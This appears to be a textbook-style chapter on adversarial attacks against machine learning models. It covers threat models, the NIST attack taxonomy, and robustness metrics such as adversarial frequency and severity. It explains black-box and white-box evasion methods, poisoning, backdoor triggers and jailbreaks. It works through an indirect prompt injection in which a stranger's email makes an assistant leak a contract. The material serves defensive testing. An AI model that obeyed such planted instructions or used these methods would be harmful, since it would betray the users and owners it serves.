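# Adversarial action as a robustness challenge: classing attacks on machine learning models and measuring exposure to them

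## What adversarial action is and how it differs from other robustness challenges

Adversarial action against a machine learning model is deliberate behaviour, by a person or a program, that aims to make the model fail or reveal something. Examples include changing a few pixels of a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, wording a request so that a chatbot gives instructions it should refuse, and planting bad records in a model's training data. Engineers treat these as part of robustness, the wider subject of how well a system keeps working when conditions change. Rain, worn sensors and unfamiliar surroundings also change conditions, but in adversarial action somebody chooses the conditions, which changes how one should measure the damage.

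A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. According to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), engineers produce one by collecting data, choosing a type of model and writing a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training adjusts the parameters until that error is small. The engineers then check the trained model on separate data, because a model that does well on its training examples may do poorly on new ones.

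A classifier is a model whose output is a category, such as "stop sign" or "healthy tissue". A language model produces text piece by piece, computing which pieces are likely to come next. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, so that its output leads to actions. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), the British publication of the field's international vocabulary, defines an agent more broadly, as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals.

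An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Take a greyscale photograph of a stop sign, 256 pixels wide and 256 high, in which each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An attacker raises or lowers each number by at most three. To a person the photograph looks the same as before, but the classifier, which had the original right, now returns "speed limit". The alteration resembles faint static. It is not random, though: as Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, explain, such changes exploit specific characteristics of the model or its training data, and attackers find them by running a search. In symbols, the search is to

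$$\text{minimise } d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model and $d$ a measure of distance that the analyst has to choose beforehand.

### Robust in the face of what?

The usual definition of robustness comes from international standards. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests for neural networks that adopts the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, counts a system as robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which no test could confirm. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, examine what it takes to make such a definition usable. If a model is robust when small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, someone still has to decide how small is small, which output must stay stable, and which changes count. Those decisions depend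 on what the system is for, so a system that is robust in one setting may not be in another. The paper replaces the single definition with two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

"Of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to hold up. Tamponi and colleagues give the examples of a video filter for children and a shoplifter detector. The filter should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some good ones. The shop may accept false alarms so long as the detector catches most thieves. If an attack made the filter let through more harmful videos but block fewer good ones, overall accuracy could stay level, and a tester who measured only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

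The 2021 NATO survey *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* lists six robustness challenges: uncertain data, varied but familiar inputs, inputs from outside the training population, limited data, novel situations and adversarial action. For a camera that reads road signs, uncertain data might be an image blurred by vibration. A stop sign at an odd angle would be a varied but familiar input. A German sign would be outside the training population if all the training photographs came from Britain. Data would be limited for a sign so rare that the developers had only a dozen pictures of it. A police officer waving traffic through a red light would be a novel situation. Adversarial action would be someone designing a sticker and putting it on a stop sign to make cars drive past without stopping.

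Of these six challenges, limited data concerns how the developers built the model, while most of the others concern what the model encounters in use. Adversarial action is the only one that involves someone's purpose. Not every system needs to be robust to all six. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a self-driving car, for which protection against attacks is crucial, with a model that an epidemiologist uses to forecast the spread of a virus, for which such protection may not matter.

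A robustness metric is, broadly, any quantity that expresses how well performance holds up under a given condition. ISO/IEC's draft uses such metrics throughout a system's life. At the start, the developers name the perturbations (changes to the input) that the system should withstand, and they choose metrics and thresholds. New risks found during design need their own thresholds. During verification, a tester compares measured results with the thresholds, taking each perturbation separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. Deployment requires new measurements because moving the network to different hardware can change its arithmetic. During operation, the team regularly collects new data and repeats the assessment. A final assessment at retirement gives the designers of the replacement a starting point.

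That scheme works best when people can list the perturbations in advance. They can more or less do this for weather, but the list of attacks keeps growing because people are working to devise new ones.

### Who chose the input

Ashmore and colleagues approach the same problem by dividing up the inputs. The input domain is everything the model can technically accept. For the greyscale classifier, that is every possible arrangement of 65,536 pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. Within it they define an operational domain (inputs to expect in the intended use), a failure domain (inputs that may arrive when another part of the system has broken) and an adversarial domain (inputs that may arrive when someone is attacking). A fly on a camera lens belongs to the operational domain because it is part of the environment, while a crack in the lens belongs to the failure domain because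 it is a fault in the system. The adversarial domain includes subtly altered pictures and also cruder inputs, such as a value that is not a number.

The division is useful because testers find their cases differently in each domain. They can find operational cases by working from the system's requirements and collecting samples in the field, and failure cases by going through the architecture and asking what each fault would do to the model's input. For adversarial cases, Ashmore and colleagues suggest only known attack methods and inputs crafted to cause some other misbehaviour, and they concede that both leave "unknown unknowns". They list measuring coverage of the adversarial domain as an open problem.

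Tools for testing robustness also go out of date. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 public software projects for this purpose and found that only five were active on 21 January 2026. Another 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main code, and the owner of the last had archived it. An inactive tool may still run well, but it will not contain attacks invented after its maintainers stopped work, so a good score from it may mean little.

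The definitions allow the three domains to overlap. A photograph blurred by fog is an operational input, but if a burglar waits for fog because he knows the camera fails in it, the same pixels are part of an attack. Someone can also crack a lens on purpose. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, which makes Austrian German an input it was not designed for. A fraudster could put on an Austrian accent to exploit this.

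Specialists distinguish adversarial action from other robustness challenges in different ways. ISO/IEC classes adversarial robustness as a form of "in-domain" robustness, meaning behaviour under special conditions inside the intended domain of use, whereas Ashmore and colleagues treat attacks as a separate domain. Owotogbe and colleagues use malicious intent as the criterion, and they note that distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data in use, can occur with or without an attacker. Intent is the more workable criterion because whether an input is adversarial depends on who selected it and why, and the input alone is often not enough to determine that.

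Selecting inputs without altering them can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, as the test set ImageNet-A shows. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare classifiers. To make ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept only those that one well-known classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the set, which is 0.5% with 200 categories. Among classifiers better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet went with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The photographs were very hard for ResNet-50 and weaker models, but newer models soon caught up. A real attacker would then select again, using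 the new model as the filter.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a tester applies ten weather effects, one at a time, to each of 100 photographs, which makes 1,000 test images. Classifier A gets each photograph wrong under exactly one effect. Classifier B gets 20 photographs wrong under all ten effects and the other 80 right under all ten.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 images | 100 | 200 |
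| Accuracy when the weather falls at random | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy when an attacker picks the weather for each photograph | 0% | 80% |

Both figures are correct, but they rank the classifiers in opposite orders. A is better if the weather comes by chance, with each effect equally likely. If an attacker can choose the weather, A is useless because every photograph has one effect that makes A fail.

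In general, let $x_i$ be one of $n$ inputs with correct label $y_i$, let $T$ be the set of changes under consideration, and let $p(t)$ be the probability that change $t$ occurs. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \in T} p(t)\,\mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i],$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{t \in T}\,\mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i].$$

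The second formula omits the probability $p(t)$ because the attacker makes the change happen, so even a change that would hardly ever happen by itself gets full weight. The formula still assumes that the attacker can't choose the photograph. If he can, any of B's twenty bad photographs will work, so 80% is little reassurance.

A tester can try all ten weather effects. In the stop sign image, each of the 65,536 pixels can take seven possible values (three steps down, three up, or no change), so the number of permitted images has more than 55,000 digits. A model could classify millions of random samples correctly and a directed search could still find an error. Researchers have disagreed about how rare such errors are. Scher and Trügler recount that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, which would make them unlikely to occur by accident.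 Goodfellow and colleagues disputed this a year later, attributing them instead to the locally linear behaviour of neural networks. How rare these errors are matters for everyday reliability, but much less for security, since a search can find a rare error as well as a common one.

Scher and Trügler warn against the opposite mistake of using a measure made for attacks to judge everyday reliability. Other researchers had proposed scoring a prediction by its distance to the nearest input that would reverse it, which is the wrong measure when errors come by chance. Suppose two fog forecasts for an airport would each flip if the humidity reading were two points higher, but one instrument is accurate to half a point and the other only to three points. The distances are equal, but the second forecast is far more likely to be wrong because of a bad reading. Scher and Trügler therefore describe the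 likely errors as a probability distribution, draw random samples from it and estimate how often the prediction changes. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it suits only inputs with few dimensions, which rules out photographs. They suggest that an insurer could use it to show a rejected applicant that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. If an applicant keeps adjusting his answers until the model accepts him, however, the insurer has to consider the worst case rather than chance errors.

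Safety engineers tend to handle rare accidents, even deadly ones, by setting a very strict limit on the probability of failure rather than by planning for the worst case. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, mention that aviation requirements go as low as one failure in a billion hours. Such a limit makes sense for random faults, but it gives no protection against an attacker who has found an input that causes a failure and can send it repeatedly.

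ISO/IEC's draft allows both approaches. A tester may estimate the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compare it with a critical level set beforehand. Alternatively, the tester may attack the network with input changes up to a fixed maximum size and report the share of inputs it misclassifies. Researchers also measure how small a change is enough to cause a misclassification, because the misclassification rate does not show this.

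### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

Evidence from image classifiers indicates that resistance to bad weather and resistance to attackers mostly do not rise and fall together, so one test cannot reliably stand in for both.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. In their illustration of why robustness must be separated from plain accuracy, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a changed one, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the changed test, though it loses far more accuracy. They therefore used 78 ordinary models to estimate the accuracy expected on the changed test from accuracy on the standard one, and called any accuracy above that estimate effective robustness. They then compared results on artificial changes with results on ImageNetV2, a new set of unaltered photographs that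 Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected earlier to reproduce the original test. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 for robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and close to zero (−0.05) for robustness to attacks.

Two sets of video frames were an exception. On these, models trained to resist attacks lost less accuracy than expected, with effective robustness averaging 6.7 percentage points on one set and 4.9 on the other. The frames in each group look nearly identical to a person, and the score depends on the worst frame in the group. Attacks similarly involve small changes and are scored on the worst case, so it is not very surprising that the training carried over. Even so, its benefit was doubtful. Among ResNet-50-type models, those trained against attacks got fewer of the worst frames right than those without such training,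 by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, because they were less accurate to begin with.

Corso and colleagues scored over 500 classifiers on five properties, across three tasks: identifying animal species, classifying land use and detecting breast cancer in tissue images. In a plain-language summary, Corso (2023) explains the properties using the example of a self-driving car. Accuracy on familiar data is how well the car drives in the city where it trained. Distribution-shift robustness is how well it drives in the suburbs or abroad, and adversarial robustness is how well it withstands traffic signs that someone has manipulated. The car is well calibrated if the lane changes it rates 99% safe succeed 99% of the time. The fifth property is the ability to flag conditions, such as extreme weather, that its training did not prepare it for.

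Corso and colleagues scored robustness to distribution shift, which arises by chance, separately from robustness to attacks, which an adversary chooses. For distribution shift, they divided a model's accuracy on each of three changed data sets by its accuracy on familiar data and averaged the results. For attacks, they ran four attack methods that could change each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range, then divided the model's remaining accuracy by its accuracy on familiar data. Before testing for correlations among the five scores, they subtracted the average for each family of training methods, so that a shared method would not produce a correlation by itself. Most $R^2$ values were below 0.2, meaning that one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another. Adversarial robustness had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on familiar data.

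Only adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and train it on the altered pictures, raised adversarial robustness substantially and consistently. It made training about ten times slower, and on the species task it somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy and robustness under distribution shift. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model improved the other properties considerably, but on the cancer task the fine-tuned models scored low against attacks.

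Both studies cover only image classifiers, and Corso and colleagues caution that the weak correlations may be specific to the range of scores their models achieved. The correlations are still a good reason to distrust any single robustness figure. Corso and colleagues average the five scores with equal weights, so a model that scored 0.9 on four properties and zero against attacks would get 0.72, ahead of a model that scored 0.7 on all five.

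## Describing the attacker: goal, access, knowledge and timing

A robustness score applies to a particular attacker, so the tester has to describe that attacker before measuring anything. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants and knows, what they can observe or change, when they act, and what limits they work under.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness needs a threat model even when nobody is worried about crime, because without one no experiment can properly refute the claim. Suppose a company says only that its stop-sign classifier is robust. A critic could paste a speed-limit sign over the photograph and unreasonably declare the claim false, while the company could dismiss any successful attack by saying it had not meant that kind. If the company instead claims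 that no change of up to three grey levels per pixel will alter the output, a single counterexample refutes it. An attack that exceeds the stated limit may show that the defence is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

The goal must be precise enough for a tester to count successes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, from targeted ones, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker chose. With $y$ for the correct label and $y^*$ for the chosen one, the two conditions are

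$$f(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') = y^*.$$

Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because any wrong label counts as success. Often only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, someone who writes malicious software wants a detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program.

An attacker's knowledge and capability are easy to confuse. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what the attacker has access to, such as the training data or the parameters, and capability as what he can alter. A former employee may have a copy of a hospital's training records but be unable to add to them. The paper also notes that researchers often treat both as either present or absent, whereas a real attacker may have seen a tenth of the records.

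Computing time is a doubtful limit to place on an attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computational effort in its definition of capability. But in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) compare two equally robust defences, one of which takes one second to attack and the other ten, and do not consider the second more robust. A time limit belongs in a threat model only if exceeding it would make the attacker lose something they value.

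### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that testers can use as a starting point. The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), numbered AI 100-2e2025 and dated March 2025. A draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), classifies attacks along the same dimensions. According to the bulletin NIST (2026) released with it on 9 November, the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December 2026, so for now the 2025 edition is the one to cite. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on page x of that edition, in the index of attacks.

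Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of system. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, as an image classifier does, and generative AI produces content such as text or pictures. The two types overlap, since a company can use a language model to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They then classify attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. A model that keeps learning from its users is still being trained after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after putting it on Twitter, because users had poisoned it through conversation.

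An attacker can aim to disrupt availability (legitimate users can't get timely service), violate integrity (the model produces what the attacker wants) or compromise privacy (the model leaks confidential information). With generative AI, an attacker can also aim for misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model. Attackers' capabilities include control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, as well as query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. Attackers of generative systems can also have resource control, which is the ability to edit a web page or document that the model will later read.

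Six main classes of attack result:

- Evasion is altering an input to a finished model so that the output is wrong. For example, a man puts on glasses with a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition system take him for someone else.
- Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the parameters. Spammers might send a mail provider millions of emails so that its filter, which learns from incoming mail, starts letting their other messages through.
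- A privacy attack is an attempt to work out something confidential about the training data or the model. An insurer might query a model trained on patients with a rare disease and infer that an applicant was one of them.
- A supply-chain attack is tampering with a component that developers get from somebody else, as when a firm downloads a free language model in which its maker has hidden a trigger phrase.
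- In direct prompting, the attacker is the system's own user, for instance someone who disguises a forbidden request so that a chatbot answers it.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on another person's behalf. A stranger's email might contain text that makes the recipient's assistant forward private messages.

Some of these classes have subdivisions that matter for measurement. A poisoner may want to ruin the model for everyone, change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, meaning a pattern that causes an error whenever it appears. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later inputs. Among privacy attacks, membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, reconstruction recovers the data itself, property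 inference reveals overall facts about it, and model extraction copies the model. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get past the model's restrictions.

Attacks in the same class can have different threat models. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same hidden text could make an assistant waste time, give false answers or leak private information. They trace prompt injection to a design flaw in language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Their taxonomy leaves out conventional hacking of the computers on which a model runs. A complete assessment of exposure has to include it, because an attacker who guesses the password to a mailbox does not need prompt injection.

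### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the parameters (white-box access) can calculate the gradient. For the stop sign photograph, this is a list of 65,536 numbers, one for each pixel, giving how quickly the classifier's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. A single calculation produces the whole list. The attacker then brightens or darkens each pixel slightly, whichever increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

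An attacker without the parameters may still see scores, such as "stop sign 93%, speed limit 4%". He can estimate the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $L$ is the error that the attacker computes from the scores, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a change to pixel $i$ alone. The naive method takes two queries per pixel, or 131,072 for one estimate. Better search methods need far fewer. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only outputs, usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

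If the system returns only the label, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to the photograph, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack, the first method for this setting, therefore starts with a picture that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants, such as a real speed-limit sign. The attacker changes this picture at random, step by step, towards the photograph of the stop sign, and discards any step that makes the classifier label it "stop sign". He ends up with a picture that looks very like the stop sign but still gets the wrong label. The attack is therefore still possible when the scores are hidden, though it takes longer.

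An attacker who cannot query the target can still train or download a substitute model, attack it with full access, and then try the same attack on the target. Attacks often transfer, partly because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. An attacker targeting a closed language model can use one with published parameters as the substitute.

In intermediate cases, called grey-box, the attacker may know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) but not its parameter values. Access can also increase over time. Model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has reconstructed enough of a model can then use white-box methods.

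### Why testers assume the attacker knows the design

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, saying that the tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Designs become known because staff change jobs, companies publish papers and customers take products apart, and the owner can't easily replace a design once that happens.

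A defence may still contain a secret if it resembles a cryptographic key, which for Carlini and colleagues means that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed set that the defender adds to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

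By this standard, a model's parameters are a poor choice of secret, because retraining a large model is expensive and researchers have already extracted one layer of parameters from commercial language models through ordinary queries. Athalye and colleagues, however, accept that a defender may keep the parameters secret. They think any compelling threat model should at least allow the attacker to know the architecture and training algorithm and to send queries.

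White-box testing is the more cautious choice. If the tester searched competently, a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. White-box testing also assumes a stronger attacker than some systems will ever face. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface available to ordinary users. A company that rents out a closed model could reasonably report both scores, but if it reports only the black-box score, readers should treat that score as valid only until someone leaks or reconstructs the model.

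### Whether real attackers need small changes

Most research on adversarial examples has assumed an attacker who may change an input only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that this assumption was not tied to any particular security problem. An attacker might prefer an imperceptible change but rarely needs one. Someone uploading a pirated film only has to keep it watchable, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs in any case. Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a situation in which those rules apply, and they called even a rough analysis of this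 kind the bare minimum.

Cases that Vassilev and colleagues collected fit the objection well, because the attackers preferred crude methods that worked. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors described a later unemployment fraud in which a man used wigs. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation. This sample may understate their skill, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked uncertain.

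Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change setting is "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the two camps overlap. The limit on the change is exact, so two laboratories can test the same claim and compare results. If the change is small enough, everyone can agree that the correct label is still the same, which is harder to guarantee when the attacker may redraw the picture. The setting also has uses apart from security. It can expose faults too rare for random trials to find, and it can show that a classifier does not recognize images as people do, for example when faint static makes it misread a stop sign.

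Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails against small changes to its input will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This is convincing when the realistic attacker can make the same small changes and others, as someone who uploads image files can. It is less convincing for an attacker with a sticker, who cannot control each pixel that reaches a car's camera. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar problem in network security, where attacks borrowed from image research tend to produce traffic or programs that could not exist. The small-change test is good for comparing training methods, but before using it to judge a product, the tester should check that the product's likely attacker could make such changes.

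### Two threat models worked out

Vassilev and colleagues observe that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because the researchers used different assumptions or methods. The two examples below show which assumptions a tester has to write down. Their figures are invented, and a real tester would have to justify each one.

The first example is a classifier that reads road signs for a car. The attacker wants the car to drive past a particular stop sign, so any label other than "stop sign" counts as a success. He acts after deployment and plays no part in training. He can put black and white stickers on the sign, as researchers have done. The stickers may cover at most a tenth of its surface, and passers-by must still recognise it as a stop sign. He cannot touch the camera or the software. The tester assumes that he knows the parameters and can make unlimited queries, because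 he can buy the same car, take it apart and practise on it for months.

The tester has to define success more precisely than the goal does. A car at 50 km/h goes from 40 metres to 10 metres before the sign in about two seconds, during which a camera taking ten pictures a second takes about twenty. If one correct reading is enough to make the car brake, the stickers must work in all twenty pictures, at changing distances and angles. The tester should also vary the light, since the attacker can't choose the weather. The result is the share of signs for which the tester found stickers that work under these conditions. A test that lets each pixel change by at most three grey levels would not measure this, because a sticker changes some pixels by much more and leaves the rest unchanged.

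This threat model excludes covering or removing the sign, and the report should say so, since either would be easier than designing stickers. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. A poor score would be reason to improve the classifier, but would not by itself show that attacks are likely.

Another example is an assistant that reads a person's email, answers questions about it and can send messages. The attacker is a stranger who knows the victim's email address and wants a copy of a confidential message, such as one containing a contract. He may send five emails of any length and wording, including text that the victim can't see. He cannot change the developer's instructions to the model, the victim's requests or other people's emails. He writes his emails from scratch, so there is no original input against which to limit the size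 of a change.

The attacker can open his own account and test emails on the same assistant as often as he likes, seeing its answers but no scores. Against the victim he gets five attempts, probably without feedback. A tester who allowed only five attempts in total would make the assistant look safer than it is. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the tester also assumes that the attacker knows which defences are in place, such as a filter that looks for hidden instructions. If the developer built the assistant on a model with published parameters, the attacker also has white-box access to that model.

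The timing depends on the victim, because the email does nothing until the assistant opens it, which may happen days later while the victim is asking about something else. The tester therefore needs a realistic mixture of requests and should average the score over them. An attempt succeeds if the contract leaves the mailbox, either in a message or in a web address that the assistant contacts. The tester should check this in the logs, because the assistant's account may be wrong. If the assistant asks for confirmation before sending, the tester must also specify in the threat model how often the simulated victim clicks "yes".

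The attacker might also want to make the assistant forward his email to everyone in the address book, which would spread the attack, or to stop it from searching the mailbox. Other goals like these need their own tests, because an assistant that never leaks a contract may still be vulnerable to either attack. Password theft and a backdoor in the underlying model are outside this threat model and need separate assessments.

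The table gives the usual quantity for each class of attack. Each figure also needs the limits under which the tester obtained it.

| Attack class | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Robust accuracy: share of inputs still classified correctly under the worst allowed change found. Adversarial frequency: share for which an allowed change causes an error. Adversarial severity: mean size of the smallest change needed, on inputs that can be attacked |
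| Poisoning to ruin a model | Loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, for a given share of poisoned data |
| Targeted or backdoor poisoning | Share of chosen or triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, for a given share of poisoned data |
| Membership inference | Share of training records correctly identified, at a fixed low rate of false alarms |
| Reconstruction and extraction of training data | Amount of training data correctly recovered |
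| Property inference | Error in the attacker's estimate of the property |
| Model extraction | Agreement between the copy and the original, for a given number of queries |
| Supply-chain attack | Success rate of the hidden trigger after the buyer's own training and checks |
| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Attack success rate (ASR): share of attack goals reached. ASR@N: share reached at least once in N attempts |
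| Indirect prompt injection | ASR for each attacker goal, over a stated mixture of user requests |
| Attacks on availability in use | Extra time or energy per request, or share of legitimate requests that fail |

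## Measuring small changes to an input: how often a model fails and how far it must be pushed

When an attacker may change an input only slightly, nearly every robustness score derives from the size of the smallest change that makes the model get a given input wrong. A tester who knows this size for each image in a test set can work out how many images an attacker could get misclassified under any limit on the change, and how easily. To find it, the tester needs a measure of distance and a way to search for small changes that cause errors.

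### Distances between images

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three distances in wide use. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel as one dimension, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

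$L_2$ and $L_\infty$ can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Suppose an attacker shifts all 65,536 pixels of the stop sign photograph by three grey levels. The $L_\infty$ distance is 3 and the $L_2$ distance is 768. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, both distances are 255. The three-level shift is therefore much smaller than the single-pixel change by $L_\infty$, but larger by $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and decline to pick a best one.

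Software often stores pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so papers write a limit of eight grey levels as 8/255, or about 0.03. The examples below use $L_\infty$ and count in grey levels.

### From distances to scores

The minimum adversarial distance of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$\rho(x) = \min\{\, d(x', x) : f(x') \neq y \,\}.$$

An image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call this quantity pointwise robustness. They compare the new label with the model's original output instead of the correct label, which makes no difference for images that the model originally got right. They then define two statistics for a chosen perturbation limit ε. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within the limit, and adversarial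 severity is the mean distance among those inputs:

$$\phi(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\rho(x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \mu(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \varepsilon].$$

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with $\rho(x) > \varepsilon$. It equals one minus the adversarial frequency when $\rho(x)$ is defined relative to the correct label.

Take ten images that two models, A and B, both classify correctly. Their minimum distances, in grey levels, are:

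- Model A: 1, 1, 2, 9, 10, 12, 12, 15, 20, 20
- Model B: 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20

At ε = 8, an attacker can fool A on three images and B on five, so A has a robust accuracy of 70% and B of 50%. At ε = 4, A still has 70%, but B has 100%. A tester who reports only one of these limits will name a different winner depending on which one it is. At higher limits the order changes again:

| Limit ε (grey levels) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
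|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Among the images that fail at ε = 8, the mean distance is 1.3 for A and 7 for B, which explains most of the disagreement. A fails on three images after very small changes but is otherwise fairly robust, while all of B's failures at ε = 8 require changes close to that limit. A is the better choice against an attacker who can alter a picture by eight grey levels. B is better if the attacker is limited to four, perhaps because a person will inspect the picture, since B is then safe on all ten images and A is not.

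### The direction of the severity figure

The name "adversarial severity" is easy to misread, because a higher number means milder severity. Bastani and colleagues state that a smaller $\mu$ is a worse severity, since a smaller change is then enough to make the model fail. When they write that a network has "low adversarial severity", they mean that its mean distance is high and that most adversarial examples are "about ε distance away" from the original. In the example, someone who sees a column headed "adversarial severity" with 1.3 for A and 7 for B could easily conclude that B has the worse severity, when it has the milder one.

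The 2021 NATO survey changes the phrase about distance when it quotes this passage, so the original is the better source for the definition. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) keeps the original meaning.

Other definitions of severity are in use. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) defines it as the mean minimum distance over all inputs, with no limit on distance, which gives 10.2 for A and 11.4 for B. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation for a software library, describes a related measure called empirical robustness, which divides the size of each successful change by the size of the original input before averaging. A report is clearer with the phrase "mean distance among the images that fail at ε = 8" in place of "severity".

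The mean distance can also get worse when the model gets better. Suppose B's developers improve it so that the image at distance 8 moves to 9. That image no longer fails at ε = 8, and the mean distance among the remaining four failures drops from 7 to 6.75. Something similar happened when Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on adversarial examples. At a limit of 20 grey levels, its adversarial frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the mean distance also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7. They regard frequency as usually the more important statistic and use the mean distance to separate models with similar frequencies. That is sensible, but the mean distance is still worth checking when the frequencies differ, because frequency at ε = 8 alone would not show A's three fragile images.

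### Which images to count

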